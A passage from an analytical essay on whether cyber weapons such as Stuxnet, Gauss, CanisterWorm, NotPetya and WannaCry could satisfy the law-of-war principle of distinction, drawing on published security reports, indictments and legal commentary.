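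Nobody outside the operation knows why the builders stopped relying on this. McDonald and colleagues infer from the more aggressive later versions and the change in the method of sabotage that 0.5 had not fully succeeded. This fits the dossier's explanation that the computers used to program the controllers were probably offline, so the attackers may have needed a worm that copied itself by many routes to be sure of reaching one, and may have accepted that it would infect other computers too. The change also looks planned, because the builders compiled the first of the later versions on 22 June 2009, twelve days before 0.5 was due to stop spreading.

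Raymond and colleagues instead blame an error, citing a 2012 *New York Times* report by David Sanger. They say the limits on the worm's copying failed, which let it infect systems in several countries and led to its discovery. An error may have made things worse, but it cannot explain why the later versions had so many more ways to spread, since somebody had to write the code for each. An escape caused by error also fits poorly with the infection histories, which trace back to five organisations that were probably suppliers or partners of the plant, not the plant itself. If so, the worm was already circulating outside Natanz before it got in, and could have spread without escaping from the plant.

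Schneier suggested that Stuxnet's developers may not have cared how far it spread, or may have wanted a wide spread to hide the real target. Complete indifference seems unlikely, because they capped the number of infections from each drive. But the cap, like earlier spread limits, may only have been meant to keep the worm hidden. A change of staff could also have played a part. McDonald and colleagues think the two code bases differ enough to suggest different developers, who may have had different priorities.

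Luck also affected how far Stuxnet spread. The March 2010 version accounts for 69 per cent of the traced infections, while the almost identical April version spread much less. Symantec suggests that the March version may have started on a computer in a department with looser security, though the samples could also be unrepresentative. If the first explanation is right, the builders could not have predicted the spread from their code, because it depended on where somebody first plugged in a drive.

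The most convincing explanation is that the attackers wanted surer access and accepted more infections to get it. This matters for distinction because they chose the restraint in Stuxnet 0.5 and could reverse it. They kept a strict test on the main payload because they needed it to sabotage the right machines unnoticed, but they loosened the limits on spread when those limits hindered access.

### Would Stuxnet have satisfied distinction?

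Many people who have assessed Stuxnet conclude that it would have complied with distinction had it been used in wartime. The question is hypothetical because Iran and the suspected attackers were not openly at war in 2009 and 2010. The sabotage would clearly have counted as an attack, since it physically damaged centrifuges and so meets even the narrowest definition any state has published. Most of the infections elsewhere would not have counted as attacks.

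The favourable verdict is reasonable insofar as it rests on how precisely the payload identified its target. But the code only checked that certain equipment was present and running at a certain speed. People had already decided that this equipment was a lawful target, and that decision is debatable.

Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, if a state enriches it much further, a bomb. Iran has always maintained that its programme is peaceful. An object's purpose can make it a military objective, and lawyers usually understand purpose as intended future use. A plant making material for a weapon could therefore qualify before any weapon exists. But delaying a bomb that a government has perhaps not decided to build may be too speculative to count as a definite military advantage. Which argument is stronger depends on intelligence about Iran's intentions that the public has not seen.

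Stuxnet's target test did not distinguish civilian from military enrichment. A centrifuge spins at much the same speed whether its uranium will end up in a reactor or a warhead. If Iran had abandoned all its military ambitions a week before the payload was due to run, the frequency converters would still have passed the test.

Discussions of the worm's precision also often leave out the people inside the plant. The payload suspended the controller's normal program while it changed the motors' speed. Symantec points out that operators who realised something was wrong might not have been able to shut the system down safely. The uranium gas in the centrifuges is toxic, and many of the staff would presumably have counted as civilians. In wartime, proportionality would have required the attacker to count the expected risk to those civilians, even though no deaths came to light.

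The duty to call off an attack raises a different problem. Stuxnet had a routine for removing itself, and the attackers could send new code through the control servers. Infected machines could then pass updates to each other inside a local network, including to machines with no internet access. In principle, this gave the attackers some ability to recall the worm. They lost it when the worm's discovery led others to redirect the servers' addresses. After that, the only remaining limit was the end date in 2012. A kill switch that depends on a server is thus likely to fail just when the attacker most needs it. An end date in the code works even if the servers are lost, but it may come far too late.

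Even if Natanz was a lawful target, a discriminate attack also had to spare everything else, and the plant's isolation made this unusually easy. Its controllers ran centrifuges, and probably no hospital or telephone network depended on them, so the attackers had few hidden dependencies to consider. Limiting the damage would have been much harder in an attack on a power grid or a shared data centre.

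Aiming the worm so precisely took exceptional intelligence about the target. The attackers had to know the model of controller, the makes of frequency converter, the normal speeds and, for version 0.5, the labels on individual devices. Symantec's analysts suppose that an insider or an earlier piece of spyware supplied the design documents, and that the attackers tested the worm on a replica with the same hardware. They estimate that five to ten core developers worked on it for perhaps six months, and Schneier cites a similar estimate of eight to ten people over the same period. Neither estimate includes the spying, which may have taken much longer.

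This knowledge stayed accurate because an enrichment plant runs in much the same way for months. Version 0.5 made this stability part of its test. At least one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them for a combined 297 days, and the valves had to be holding steady. Whenever engineers loaded a new configuration onto a controller, the worm examined the layout again. These checks would be of little use on an office network where people add and remove machines every day. Stuxnet shows that a state can confine a destructive payload to one site if it knows the site intimately and the site hardly changes. It is much weaker evidence that a state could do the same with targets that it knows less well or that share equipment with civilians.

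### Reuse by other attackers

Unlike a bomb, which destroys itself when it explodes, Stuxnet left working copies on computers all over the world, and anyone who found one could study it. This creates a second route to civilian harm because somebody else may use the same code or methods on targets the original attacker would have avoided.

According to the analysis that Schneier quotes, later attackers will copy the route through contractors, and Stuxnet was particularly costly because its builders had imposed constraints on themselves, such as disguising the damage. An attacker who does not mind being noticed can save that expense. Such an attacker would probably also drop the target test, since it describes Natanz and is useless anywhere else. The resulting weapon could still spread and tamper with controllers, but it would lack the test that protected other factories.

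Lewis's *In Defense of Stuxnet* rejects the idea that the worm made the world more dangerous. He argues that people who fear this underestimate how much risk already existed and how quickly many armed forces were building up cyber capabilities. Symantec's timeline gives him some support, because it shows that Stuxnet's builders were partly working with methods that others already had. A criminal program was exploiting one of Stuxnet's best-known Windows flaws in November 2008, and a security magazine had published another in April 2009. Stuxnet also used a flaw that Conficker had exploited.

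Later incidents have not settled the argument. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks on industrial systems, describes an attack on a German steel mill, reported in 2014, that prevented the controlled shutdown of a blast furnace and caused massive damage. It was the second publicly documented cyberattack to destroy industrial equipment, after Stuxnet, but the survey describes no technical link between the two. In December 2015, attackers cut power at three Ukrainian electricity companies by stealing passwords and operating the control screens themselves, which required nothing like Stuxnet. The survey also covers PLC-Blaster, a research worm that Spenneberg, Brüggemann and Schwartke presented in 2016 to show that a program could spread from one controller to another.

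The closest known imitation is IRONGATE, which shares several techniques with Stuxnet but appears to come from a different group and worked only against simulated controllers. So far there is no well-documented case of someone reusing Stuxnet's code to harm civilians, and Lewis's scepticism has held up better than the direst warnings. But Stuxnet's influence is harder to trace than its code. It showed publicly that a worm could reach an isolated plant and break its machinery, and later attackers could learn from that without leaving any trace in their programs.

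The law gives attackers little reason to think about this, because proportionality probably does not cover a crime that a stranger commits with the same methods years later. Attackers can still reduce the danger by encrypting the payload so that outsiders cannot read it, as Gauss's builders did, or by telling software companies about the flaws once the operation is over. Microsoft fixed the printing flaw that Stuxnet used only in September 2010, after researchers had found it in the worm and about fifteen months after the first version to use it. Telling Microsoft earlier would have protected computer users everywhere, but it would also have closed one of the attackers' ways into Natanz.

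## Gauss and CanisterWorm: a test for one machine and a test for a country

Analysts could read Stuxnet's target test once they had the code, which helped them connect the worm to Natanz. Gauss, a spying program from 2011, had a hidden payload that opens only on a computer with a particular configuration, and nobody outside the operation seems to have opened it yet. CanisterWorm, which a criminal group released in March 2026, used a much cruder test, running its wiper on machines whose clock or language settings suggested Iran. Gauss's test may fit a single machine and CanisterWorm's fits a whole country, but neither could establish whether a machine served the military.

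### A payload that nobody has opened

Kaspersky, the Russian security company that had identified Flame, found Gauss in June 2012 while searching for related programs. *Gauss*, the technical report on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes modules that collected passwords, browsing data and details of each computer and its network. Some of the code targeted customers of Lebanese banks. Kaspersky attributed Gauss and Flame to the same makers because the two programs shared so much code. It considered both the work of a state but did not name one.

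By 31 July 2012 Kaspersky had counted about 2,500 computers infected with Gauss, including 1,660 in Lebanon, 483 in Israel and 261 in the Palestinian Territory. The real total may have been in the tens of thousands, because the count covered only computers running Kaspersky's products.

The hidden payload travelled on USB sticks. One module of Gauss put a second spying program on sticks plugged into an infected computer, and some versions of that program had encrypted sections. Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* explains that the program builds a decryption key from features of the computer it is on, including the name of an installed program. The payload runs only on a computer whose features produce the right key, and stays unreadable on any other.

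An ordinary target test compares the machine with a description stored in the code. Anyone who captures the code can read the description, and can remove the comparison and run the payload anyway. Gauss, by contrast, contains no readable description, and its payload cannot be decrypted without the right key.

Kaspersky's researchers tried millions of combinations of known program names without success. They then published samples of the encrypted data and asked cryptographers for help. Ten years later, *Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation* (2022), a survey of how malware authors use encryption to hide their code, reported no known decryption of the payload. Nobody appears to have announced a solution since.

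The test may fit more than one machine. Kaspersky wrote that the payload was meant to "surgically target a certain system (or systems)". Nobody outside the operation knows which configuration opens the payload, so the 2022 survey goes beyond the evidence when it refers to a unique target on a network with no internet connection. The payload would open on any computer with the right features. If an army unit and an accounting firm had both installed the same rare program in the same way, it would open for both. Still, millions of guesses have failed, which suggests that the features are unusual, because a payload tied to popular software would probably have opened.

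The encryption restricted only the hidden payload, not the theft of passwords and bank details or the infection of USB sticks. Kaspersky could read the list of modules on about 1,700 infected computers, and at least 1,220 of them had the module that infects sticks. The number of sticks that carried the encrypted sections is unknown. Each infected stick had a counter that started at 30 and fell by one whenever the spying program ran from it. At zero, the program removed itself. Securelist's question-and-answer page *Gauss* interprets this as a way to avoid detection.

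### What outsiders cannot check

People could argue about whether Stuxnet would have satisfied distinction because they knew what its payload did and what equipment it looked for. They don't know either of these things about Gauss. Its payload might destroy data, sabotage machinery or just do more spying, and spying would not be an attack on any of the published views. Kaspersky noted that the payload is large enough to contain code like Stuxnet's for interfering with industrial equipment. That is a reason to take it seriously, but code for many other purposes would also fit. Two of the US government's cyber response teams, ICS-CERT and US-CERT, could say only in 2012 that the payload had "unknown functionality" and that they were still evaluating the malware.

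Schouwenberg, a Kaspersky researcher, told Dark Reading that decrypting the payload would not directly reveal which configuration the attackers were looking for (*Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption*). He thought outsiders might never learn it unless someone confirmed a case in which the payload had run. Even the exact configuration would only describe a computer, and investigators would still have to find out who owned it and what the owner used it for.

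This makes it hard to hold anyone to account. If a state admitted to building Gauss and cited the encryption as proof of its care, the encryption would be good evidence that the state cared where the payload opened, but not that the target was military or that the payload would do no harm beyond it. Only the builders, and any lawyers or officials they chose to show the code to, could check these things. People in Lebanon with an infected USB stick may have been carrying a weapon with no way to find out what it was for.

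Encrypting Gauss's payload benefited the public because criminals who found the malware could not reuse that payload. But the encryption also prevented researchers who might have warned the victims from reading it.

According to the 2022 survey, hiding a payload this way works only if it runs on few machines, because an analyst will eventually see it run if it runs on many. An attacker who wants to keep a payload secret therefore has a selfish reason to keep its target test narrow. TeamPCP, the group behind CanisterWorm, had no such reason, since its members boasted about their break-ins on Telegram.

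### A wiper for machines on Tehran time

TeamPCP became known in late 2025 for breaking into companies' cloud systems, stealing passwords and extorting the owners. On 19 March 2026 it slipped password-stealing code into official releases of Trivy, a tool programmers use to check software for security flaws. That weekend it used the same infrastructure to distribute a wiper. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) described this as a financially motivated group's attempt to inject itself into the Iran war. There is no public evidence that the group acted for a state.

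Eriksen, in *CanisterWorm Gets Teeth*, analysed the wiper for the security company Aikido. It checked whether the machine's time zone or language setting indicated Iran, and whether the machine belonged to a cluster, a group of machines that run programs under common management. In the first versions this led to four outcomes:

| | Settings suggest Iran | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Machine in a cluster | Wipe every machine in the cluster | Install a backdoor on every machine in the cluster |
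| Machine on its own | Wipe the machine | Do nothing |

The settings of the machine where the program started therefore determined what it tried to do to the whole cluster. A company in Istanbul, for example, might have a cluster of forty servers, with one set to Tehran time for an Iranian customer. The program would try to wipe all forty if it started on that server, but would try to put a backdoor on all forty if it started on any other.

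Most of the non-Iranian machines were victims too, because they received the backdoor, which checked for instructions every 50 minutes and ran whatever program the group supplied. A third version of the wiper also spread by itself to other machines on the local network and repeated the Iran check on each. It installed the backdoor on every machine not identified as Iranian, including those outside clusters, which earlier versions had left alone. In that version, the check determined only which kind of harm a machine suffered.

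Outsiders also had less chance of shutting the operation down than they had with Stuxnet, and whether the attack stopped was largely up to TeamPCP. The group kept its instructions on a blockchain-based service that resists removal and stays online as long as the operators pay its fees.

Eriksen told Krebs on Security that the wiper was active only briefly over the weekend, while TeamPCP repeatedly took it down, changed it and put it back. At other times the same address sent visitors to a music video. He said there was no reliable way to tell whether the wiper had destroyed any data. He also thought the Iran theme might just be a way of getting attention. That is plausible, because TeamPCP usually makes money by stealing data and extorting its owners, and wiping a machine leaves the group little to sell back. CanisterWorm is therefore good evidence of the kind of target test some attackers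 are willing to use, but little evidence of how much damage such a test causes in practice.

TeamPCP tried something similar in May. Another of its worms had a one-in-six chance of wiping a machine with Israeli or Iranian settings. A week after that worm appeared, the bulletin *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) still listed a verified wipe among the developments to watch for. Wiping machines at random lowers the number of victims but doesn't change the share who are civilians. If 600 machines matched, about 100 would lose their data, and a matching machine in a clinic would be as likely to be wiped as one in a barracks. It is also hard to see what military purpose wiping machines in both Israel and Iran would serve.

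### Malware that spares its own neighbours

Malware authors checked language settings long before this. Raymond and colleagues list two worms from 2001 that did so: Code Red checked for English versions of Windows, and Code Red II for Chinese ones. Conficker's first version spared computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout or a Ukrainian internet address. Later, ransomware gangs such as REvil and DarkSide built programs that stopped running on computers with Russian language settings.

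The usual explanation for the ransomware is that criminals attract less interest from the local police if they spare people in their own country. The same motive may explain Conficker's exclusion. Neither case suggests much concern for civilians, since both left civilians in other countries exposed.

MyDoom, an email worm from 2004, came closer to checking for military status. According to Raymond and colleagues, it avoided internet domains ending in .gov and .mil, which belong to the American government and armed forces. Its author may have wanted to avoid provoking them. The result was roughly the reverse of what distinction requires, because the worm spared military addresses and went to civilian ones.

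CanisterWorm selected Iranian computers for destruction using the same kind of information that Conficker had used to exempt Ukrainian ones. A Ukrainian whose computer Conficker misidentified as foreign faced the same risk as everyone else, but a foreigner whose computer CanisterWorm misidentified as Iranian could lose their data. Both programs also acted when either of two features matched, a rule that protected more people from Conficker but exposed more machines to destruction by CanisterWorm.

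### Why a country setting says nothing about military status

A time zone or language setting, like a keyboard layout, is at best evidence of where people live or what language they speak. Neither is a reason to attack someone under the law of war, because the civilians of an enemy country are still civilians.

Most matching machines will therefore be ones an attacker must not target, such as those in Iranian hospitals, schools, shops and homes. Some of the others will have little to do with Iran. An Iranian student in Toronto may set a laptop to Farsi. An aid agency's office in Tehran will probably keep its computers on local time, and a foreign company might set a server for Iranian customers to Tehran time.

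The test also misses many machines that an attacker at war with Iran could lawfully strike. Administrators often set servers to universal time and leave the language in English, and an Iranian military server with these settings would not match. CanisterWorm was also unlikely to reach many military systems. Krebs on Security cites a January 2026 profile of TeamPCP by the security firm Flare, which found that 97 per cent of the servers the group had compromised were in the commercial clouds of Microsoft and Amazon. Few Iranian military systems are likely to be there.

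Even a test that established with certainty that a machine was in Iran would not have shown whether the machine was a military objective.

Gauss has a different weakness. Its test may identify the right machine almost perfectly, but it doesn't establish the machine's legal status. As with a serial number, someone has to determine that separately. Gauss's builders had a particular configuration in mind, so they could have studied whoever was using it and determined the machine's status before release. Whether they did is unknown.

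TeamPCP could not have examined the individual machines that CanisterWorm would wipe, even in principle, because nobody knew in advance which machines those would be. If a state used the same test in a war, its planners could not fulfil their duty to verify each target, because a list of time zones does not identify particular targets.

### One error in a thousand

Even a program whose target test has a very low error rate can hit many wrong machines if it spreads far enough. Suppose the test wrongly identifies 0.1 per cent of non-target machines as targets. The program will hit about one wrong machine if it reaches 1,000, and about 100 if it reaches 100,000, which is about as many as Symantec counted for Stuxnet.

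The proportion of wrong hits also depends on how rare the real targets are. If 10 of the 100,000 machines are real targets and the test recognises all of them, the payload will run on about 110 machines, about 100 of which belong to bystanders. A planner who knew only that the test was right 99.9 per cent of the time might expect a much lower proportion of wrong hits.

Builders would also struggle to measure such an error rate before release. If they tried the test on 500 machines that were not targets, they would have about a six in ten chance of seeing no errors. The test would then look perfect, much as the Morris worm's one-copy limit may have looked harmless in small trials.

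Errors may also be spread unevenly. Suppose the 100,000 machines belong to 1,000 clusters of 100 each, and the malware uses one machine's settings to decide whether to hit the whole cluster, as with CanisterWorm. If the test is wrong about one cluster in a thousand, the expected number of wrongly hit machines is still about 100, but they may all belong to the same hospital. A hospital can usually carry on without one computer but may have to turn patients away if it loses a hundred, so the average number of errors is a poor guide to expected civilian harm.

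All these figures depend on the assumption that a "target" is something the law allows the attacker to hit, which is false for a test like CanisterWorm's. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 machines have Iranian settings, and 20 of those 2,000 are military objectives. A program that reads every setting correctly will wipe all 2,000, of which 1,980, or 99 per cent, are civilian. Those 1,980 are about 2 per cent of all the civilian machines the program reached, which is twenty times the error rate in the first example.

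## NotPetya and WannaCry: worms without a target test

CanisterWorm used a crude country test to decide where to run its wiper, but NotPetya and WannaCry had no target test. NotPetya was a wiper that struck Ukraine in June 2017. Its builders aimed it only by choosing where to release it, and it went on to disable computers at a Danish shipping line, an American drugmaker and two Pennsylvania hospitals. WannaCry had spread worldwide six weeks earlier. It stopped after a researcher registered a web domain without knowing what that would do.

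### Aiming by point of release

M.E.Doc is a popular Ukrainian accounting program that businesses use to send tax information to the government. In spring 2017 attackers got into the system that distributed its updates. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, describes what followed. On 27 June, the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, computers that requested an update between about 12:14 and 3:31 p.m. Moscow time received NotPetya. The worm copied itself to other computers on the same network, encrypted their files and demanded $300 in bitcoin. The demand was a pretence, because the attackers could not have restored the files even if victims paid.

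Releasing a worm through Ukrainian tax software aims it at Ukraine, since nearly everyone who uses the software does business there, but this only determines where the worm starts. Foreign companies with Ukrainian offices file taxes there too, and those offices often share a network with the rest of the company. The Slovak antivirus company ESET (2017) found that affected companies abroad had private network connections to branches or business partners in Ukraine. Suppose a manufacturer has 15 computers in Lviv and 20,000 in other countries, all on one network. A single update in Lviv can expose all of them.

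NotPetya had one partial limit on its spread. WannaCry searched the internet for machines with a particular Windows flaw, while NotPetya, according to ESET, used the same flaw only against computers on the local network. This probably protected many home computers but did little for companies whose private networks crossed several continents.

The payload had no comparable limit. Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano (2021), in *Limiting Viral Spread*, compared NotPetya with Stuxnet and found that NotPetya had no mechanism for telling targets from other machines before damaging them. It did check for certain antivirus programs, but their presence doesn't show who owns a computer.

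Even inside Ukraine, NotPetya's first victims were mostly civilian, because it was released through tax software that runs in the accounts departments of shops, banks and newspapers. A worm released this way could reach a military network only by chance.

### The damage

NotPetya disabled computers at Ukrainian banks, newspapers and electricity companies. The Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade also names airports and a metro. Cash machines in Kyiv stopped working, and staff at Chernobyl had to monitor radiation by hand, according to PortSwigger's *Russia accused of being responsible for one of 2017’s biggest cybersecurity incidents*. Cisco Talos, a security research group that helped investigate, cites a Ukrainian police count of more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine alone.

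The largest documented losses were abroad. FedEx spent about $400 million recovering from the attack on its Dutch subsidiary TNT Express. An American drugmaker that the indictment does not name spent more than $500 million. This was almost certainly Merck, which SC Media lists among the main victims. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers. Fortune (2018) reports that Maersk spent up to $300 million replacing machines. That would be about $5,700 each, so the figure probably includes business lost when the attack closed ports.

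These losses add up to about $1.2 billion. The usual worldwide estimate is $10 billion. People often attribute that figure to the White House, but its public statement of February 2018 gave only "billions of dollars". CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* gives "as much as $10 billion" as the upper end of estimates, without a breakdown. With thousands of victims, the true total could be that high, but almost $9 billion of it would have to come from companies other than the three best known.

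It is also unclear how much of the damage was in Ukraine. PortSwigger reports an ESET estimate that 80 per cent of infections were there. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) restates this as 80 per cent of the damage, while Kaminska and colleagues write that most of the damage was outside Ukraine. Their claim and ESET's estimate can both be right, because one infected network at a global company may cost more than hundreds at small Ukrainian firms.

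NotPetya reached Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, 60 doctors' offices and 18 other sites, through a connection to another infected organisation. Staff lost access to patients' histories and laboratory results, so they had to repeat tests before operations. The systems used in cardiology, radiology and surgery were unavailable for about a week, and some administrative systems for almost a month. Recovery cost more than $2 million, which is small compared with Maersk's losses, but the financial cost is a poor measure of the risk to patients.

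The timing matters for the duty to call off an attack. According to the indictment, the first Heritage Valley computer was infected at about 7:23 a.m. local time, or 2:23 p.m. in Moscow. That was just over two hours after the release began, and the attackers kept distributing the worm for another hour. They may not have known about the hospitals, and stopping the distribution by then would not have helped Heritage Valley, because the worm was already spreading there by itself.

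### Whether the attackers expected the wider spread

Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, and several other governments joined them. EuRepoC's *Major Cyber Incident*, an entry in a European database of cyberattacks, records attributions to the GRU and its Unit 74455. Russia denied responsibility, noting that the worm had also infected Russian computers. Those infections are weak evidence of innocence, because a worm without a target test can easily hit its makers' own country, but they are relevant to what the attackers intended.

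ESET concluded three days after the attack that the attackers had underestimated how far the worm would spread and lost control of it. The evidence it published concerns how the attackers got into the update system, not what they expected to happen. But ESET also describes ransomware that was released in May, apparently through the same accounting software. That ransomware spread automatically inside company networks and stayed mostly in Ukraine. ESET thought it might have been a test, in which case it may have led the attackers to expect that the later worm would stay mostly in Ukraine too. The damage to Russian companies also fits ESET's conclusion, since a government planning worldwide disruption would presumably have tried to spare its own economy.

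Schouwenberg, who had worked on Gauss at Kaspersky, disagrees in an essay for Vice. He argues that skilled attackers with months of access to the accounting software must have known it had foreign users, and he sees no sign that they tried to confine the attack to Ukraine. The indictment, which is more recent than ESET's analysis, gives his case some support. Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has an identification number. From April, the attackers' altered updates made users' computers send these numbers to the software's update server, and the attackers looked up some to identify the organisations. The indictment does not date these lookups, and by its account the numbers reached the attackers' own server only on 27 June, the day of the attack. So the attackers may never have studied a full list of users. But they had been learning how the software and the numbers worked since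 April, so they probably knew that foreign companies with Ukrainian offices used the software too. The indictment mentions no attempt to keep the worm from reaching these companies.

Kaminska and colleagues go further and treat the collection of these numbers as a sign that the attackers wanted the worm to spread widely. Collecting them shows an interest in who used the software, but it doesn't show a wish to hit every user. Spies also need to know whose computers they have entered, and ESET suspected that the group had used the same updates for quieter intrusions. The indictment's claim that several of the officers celebrated afterwards calls for the same caution, because they did so around the day of the attack and may have been celebrating the damage in Ukraine.

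Schouwenberg also raises the possibility that Russia meant to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine, though he thinks nobody can prove a motive without access to the GRU's plans. The losses in Russia count against this motive, and so does the ransomware disguise, since a punishment works best if the victims recognise it as one. The companies might have recognised it anyway.

On the public evidence, the attackers most likely tolerated the wider spread. They probably knew enough about the software to foresee at least some foreign damage, and they took no known step to prevent it, but nobody has shown that they wanted it. They may still have been surprised by the scale, since they could have accepted damage to a few dozen foreign offices without expecting to halt a global shipping company.

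### NotPetya under the law of war

Schmitt and Jeffrey Biller, a US Air Force lawyer, argued within weeks that NotPetya was a war crime if Russia was behind it and if it counted as an attack. According to CyberScoop's *Tallinn Manual author*, they reasoned that the law of war applied because Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict. They said banks, media organisations and hospitals are rarely military objectives. Power companies and airports sometimes are, but Schmitt and Biller saw no evidence that disabling the ones NotPetya hit offered any military advantage. They also said the attackers could not direct the worm once they had released it.

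Much of this argument would hold even if NotPetya had never left Ukraine. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* names the primary targets as Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors, and most organisations in these sectors are civilian. The debate about NotPetya's wider spread, though prominent, therefore matters less to the overall verdict than to the question of which rule the attackers broke abroad.

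If the attackers meant to hit foreign companies, they directed an attack at civilian objects, which is the plainest violation of distinction. If they merely accepted the spread, the attack is better described as indiscriminate, because they released a weapon whose effects they knew they could not limit. If they did not foresee the spread, the question is whether they should have, which Biller considers a factual judgement for each case. Ignorance would be a poor excuse here, because the attackers had been studying the software since April.

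All of this assumes that NotPetya was an attack in the legal sense. It would be one under France's interpretation, since the computers stopped providing their service. States that require hardware to have been replaced would find it harder to classify NotPetya as an attack, because it destroyed data but left the components intact. Maersk replaced tens of thousands of machines, according to Fortune, but a company may buy a new computer because that is quicker than repairing the old one. Even a state that requires physical harm might count NotPetya as an attack if the attackers could reasonably have expected injuries from disabling hospitals and power companies.

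Biller first asks whether the attacking state is in an armed conflict with the state it affects. On that approach, the law of war applied to NotPetya's attack on a bank in Kyiv, but only peacetime rules applied to a hospital in Pennsylvania that the same program hit on the same day. Kaminska and colleagues want to close this gap with a non-binding peacetime norm that states should design cyber operations to avoid indiscriminate damage. A state could breach the norm even through negligence, so investigators could judge a program from its code without having to establish its makers' intent.

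The White House called NotPetya "reckless and indiscriminate", and Britain condemned its "indiscriminate design". This wording is close to legal language, but no state had formally declared NotPetya a breach of international law when Kaminska and colleagues wrote in 2021. A plausible reason is that other states could then apply the same legal standard to the accusing state's own operations.

### WannaCry in the National Health Service

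WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017, encrypting files and demanding payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. The best account of its effect on civilians is the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog on the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The NHS was not a specific target. Its computers were vulnerable mostly because staff had not installed a Windows patch Microsoft had released in March.

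WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. It infected 34 of them, locking staff out of devices, and also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The other 46 trusts were not infected but still reported disruption. Some had switched off their email and other systems as a precaution, and some had lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. A count of infections would therefore miss more than half of the disrupted trusts.

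Five trusts had to send emergency patients to other hospitals. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at 19,494 by assuming the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments. At least 139 patients with an urgent referral for possible cancer had an appointment cancelled. The worm also infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment. That was 1 per cent of the NHS's diagnostic equipment, but the figure excludes scanners and other devices that staff disconnected to protect them.

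NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because harm would be reported only if someone connected a patient's later decline to a delayed scan or a longer ambulance journey. Nobody recorded how many patients the five trusts diverted, so it would be difficult to check for missed cases.

### What the kill switch was for

In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher writing as MalwareTech, describes how he stopped WannaCry. He obtained a copy of the worm and noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web domain. He registered the domain, as he had several thousand others that year, so that he could count infected computers as they made contact.

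An employee then told Hutchins that registering the domain had triggered the encryption. Hutchins ran the worm again and nothing happened, but when he blocked its connection to the domain, it encrypted his test machine. The employee was wrong, because WannaCry quit if it got a response from the domain and encrypted the computer only if it did not. The National Audit Office dates the activation of this kill switch to the evening, but by Hutchins's account he had registered the domain earlier and only understood the effect that evening.

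One explanation, from a *Guardian* report quoted by BGR, is that WannaCry's author built in an emergency stop. Hutchins came to believe that the check was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in an isolated test environment that answers every web request, even one to a domain that does not exist. Malware can therefore be written to quit if it gets an answer from a domain its author knows is unregistered. Once Hutchins registered the domain, infected computers got an answer too, and WannaCry quit as it would have in a test environment.

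His explanation is more convincing. Someone who wanted a reliable emergency stop would have little reason to leave the domain for anyone to register, and other malware had already used a similar trick to detect test environments. Three days after the outbreak, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new sample that used the same mechanism with a different domain, which Check Point's researchers promptly registered, triggering the mechanism. It is harder to explain why whoever released this sample kept a check that was by then publicly known. They may have wanted a way to stop it, or they may have been imitators who edited a program they did not fully understand.

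If Hutchins is right, the WannaCry feature that protected the most civilians was a mistake by the worm's author, who meant it to protect the worm from researchers but inadvertently gave one of them control over the worm.

### The limits of a kill switch

Registering the domain prevented a great deal of damage. The worm had been active since about 9 a.m. British time, and a fast-spreading worm infects many of its victims late in its spread. If infections double every hour, for example, stopping the worm an hour sooner halves the final number. NHS bodies later identified 92 more organisations, including 21 trusts, whose systems were contacting the domain. Some may have been doing their own security work, but others had probably been infected after Hutchins registered the domain, so the worm did not encrypt their files.

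The switch did not unlock computers that WannaCry had already locked. Of the 34 trusts where the worm locked staff out, 29 were in the north, the Midlands or the east of England, and NHS England thinks this is because it reached those regions earlier in the day. Two hospitals were still diverting emergency patients four days after the worm had stopped locking new machines.

The kill switch also worked only where a computer could reach the domain, so disconnecting from the internet as a precaution could backfire. A hospital that cut its connection to keep the worm out, not knowing that one computer inside was already infected, would also have cut that computer off from the switch.

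For months, people's safety also depended partly on Hutchins keeping the domain online. His servers came dangerously close to their maximum load on the first afternoon, and organisations were still contacting the domain in September. If the servers had failed, or if an internet provider had blocked the domain because malware was using it, copies of the worm that started up afterwards would have begun locking computers again.

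A kill switch works only in versions of a worm that contain it. Hutchins warned that the attackers could remove the check and release the worm again, so the only lasting protection was to install Microsoft's patch.

A switch like WannaCry's would also be a problem for a state at war, because anyone could trigger it. That was good for the NHS, but it would let an enemy disable the weapon for $10.69. Armed forces would prefer a switch that only they can use. Civilians would then have to wait for the attacker to notice the harm and decide to end it. The attacker might be reluctant, because the switch would also keep the worm from spreading to any military computers it had not yet reached.

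## Viasat and the Ukraine wipers: shared systems and confined attacks

NotPetya's makers chose where to release their worm but had little control over it afterwards. In 2022, during Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the same military unit was probably behind several wipers that mostly stayed inside networks it had picked beforehand and did little known damage elsewhere. Many of the chosen networks, however, belonged to civilian bodies. On the morning of the invasion, Russia also disabled tens of thousands of modems on a commercial satellite network that the Ukrainian army used. That attack had a plausible military target but cut off civilians across Europe.

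### The attack on KA-SAT

KA-SAT, a satellite owned by the American company Viasat, provides broadband in much of Europe. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) says attackers got into the part of the network used to manage it and sent commands to a large number of modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. Large numbers of modems dropped off the network over 45 minutes, starting at about 4:15 UTC on 24 February. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service.

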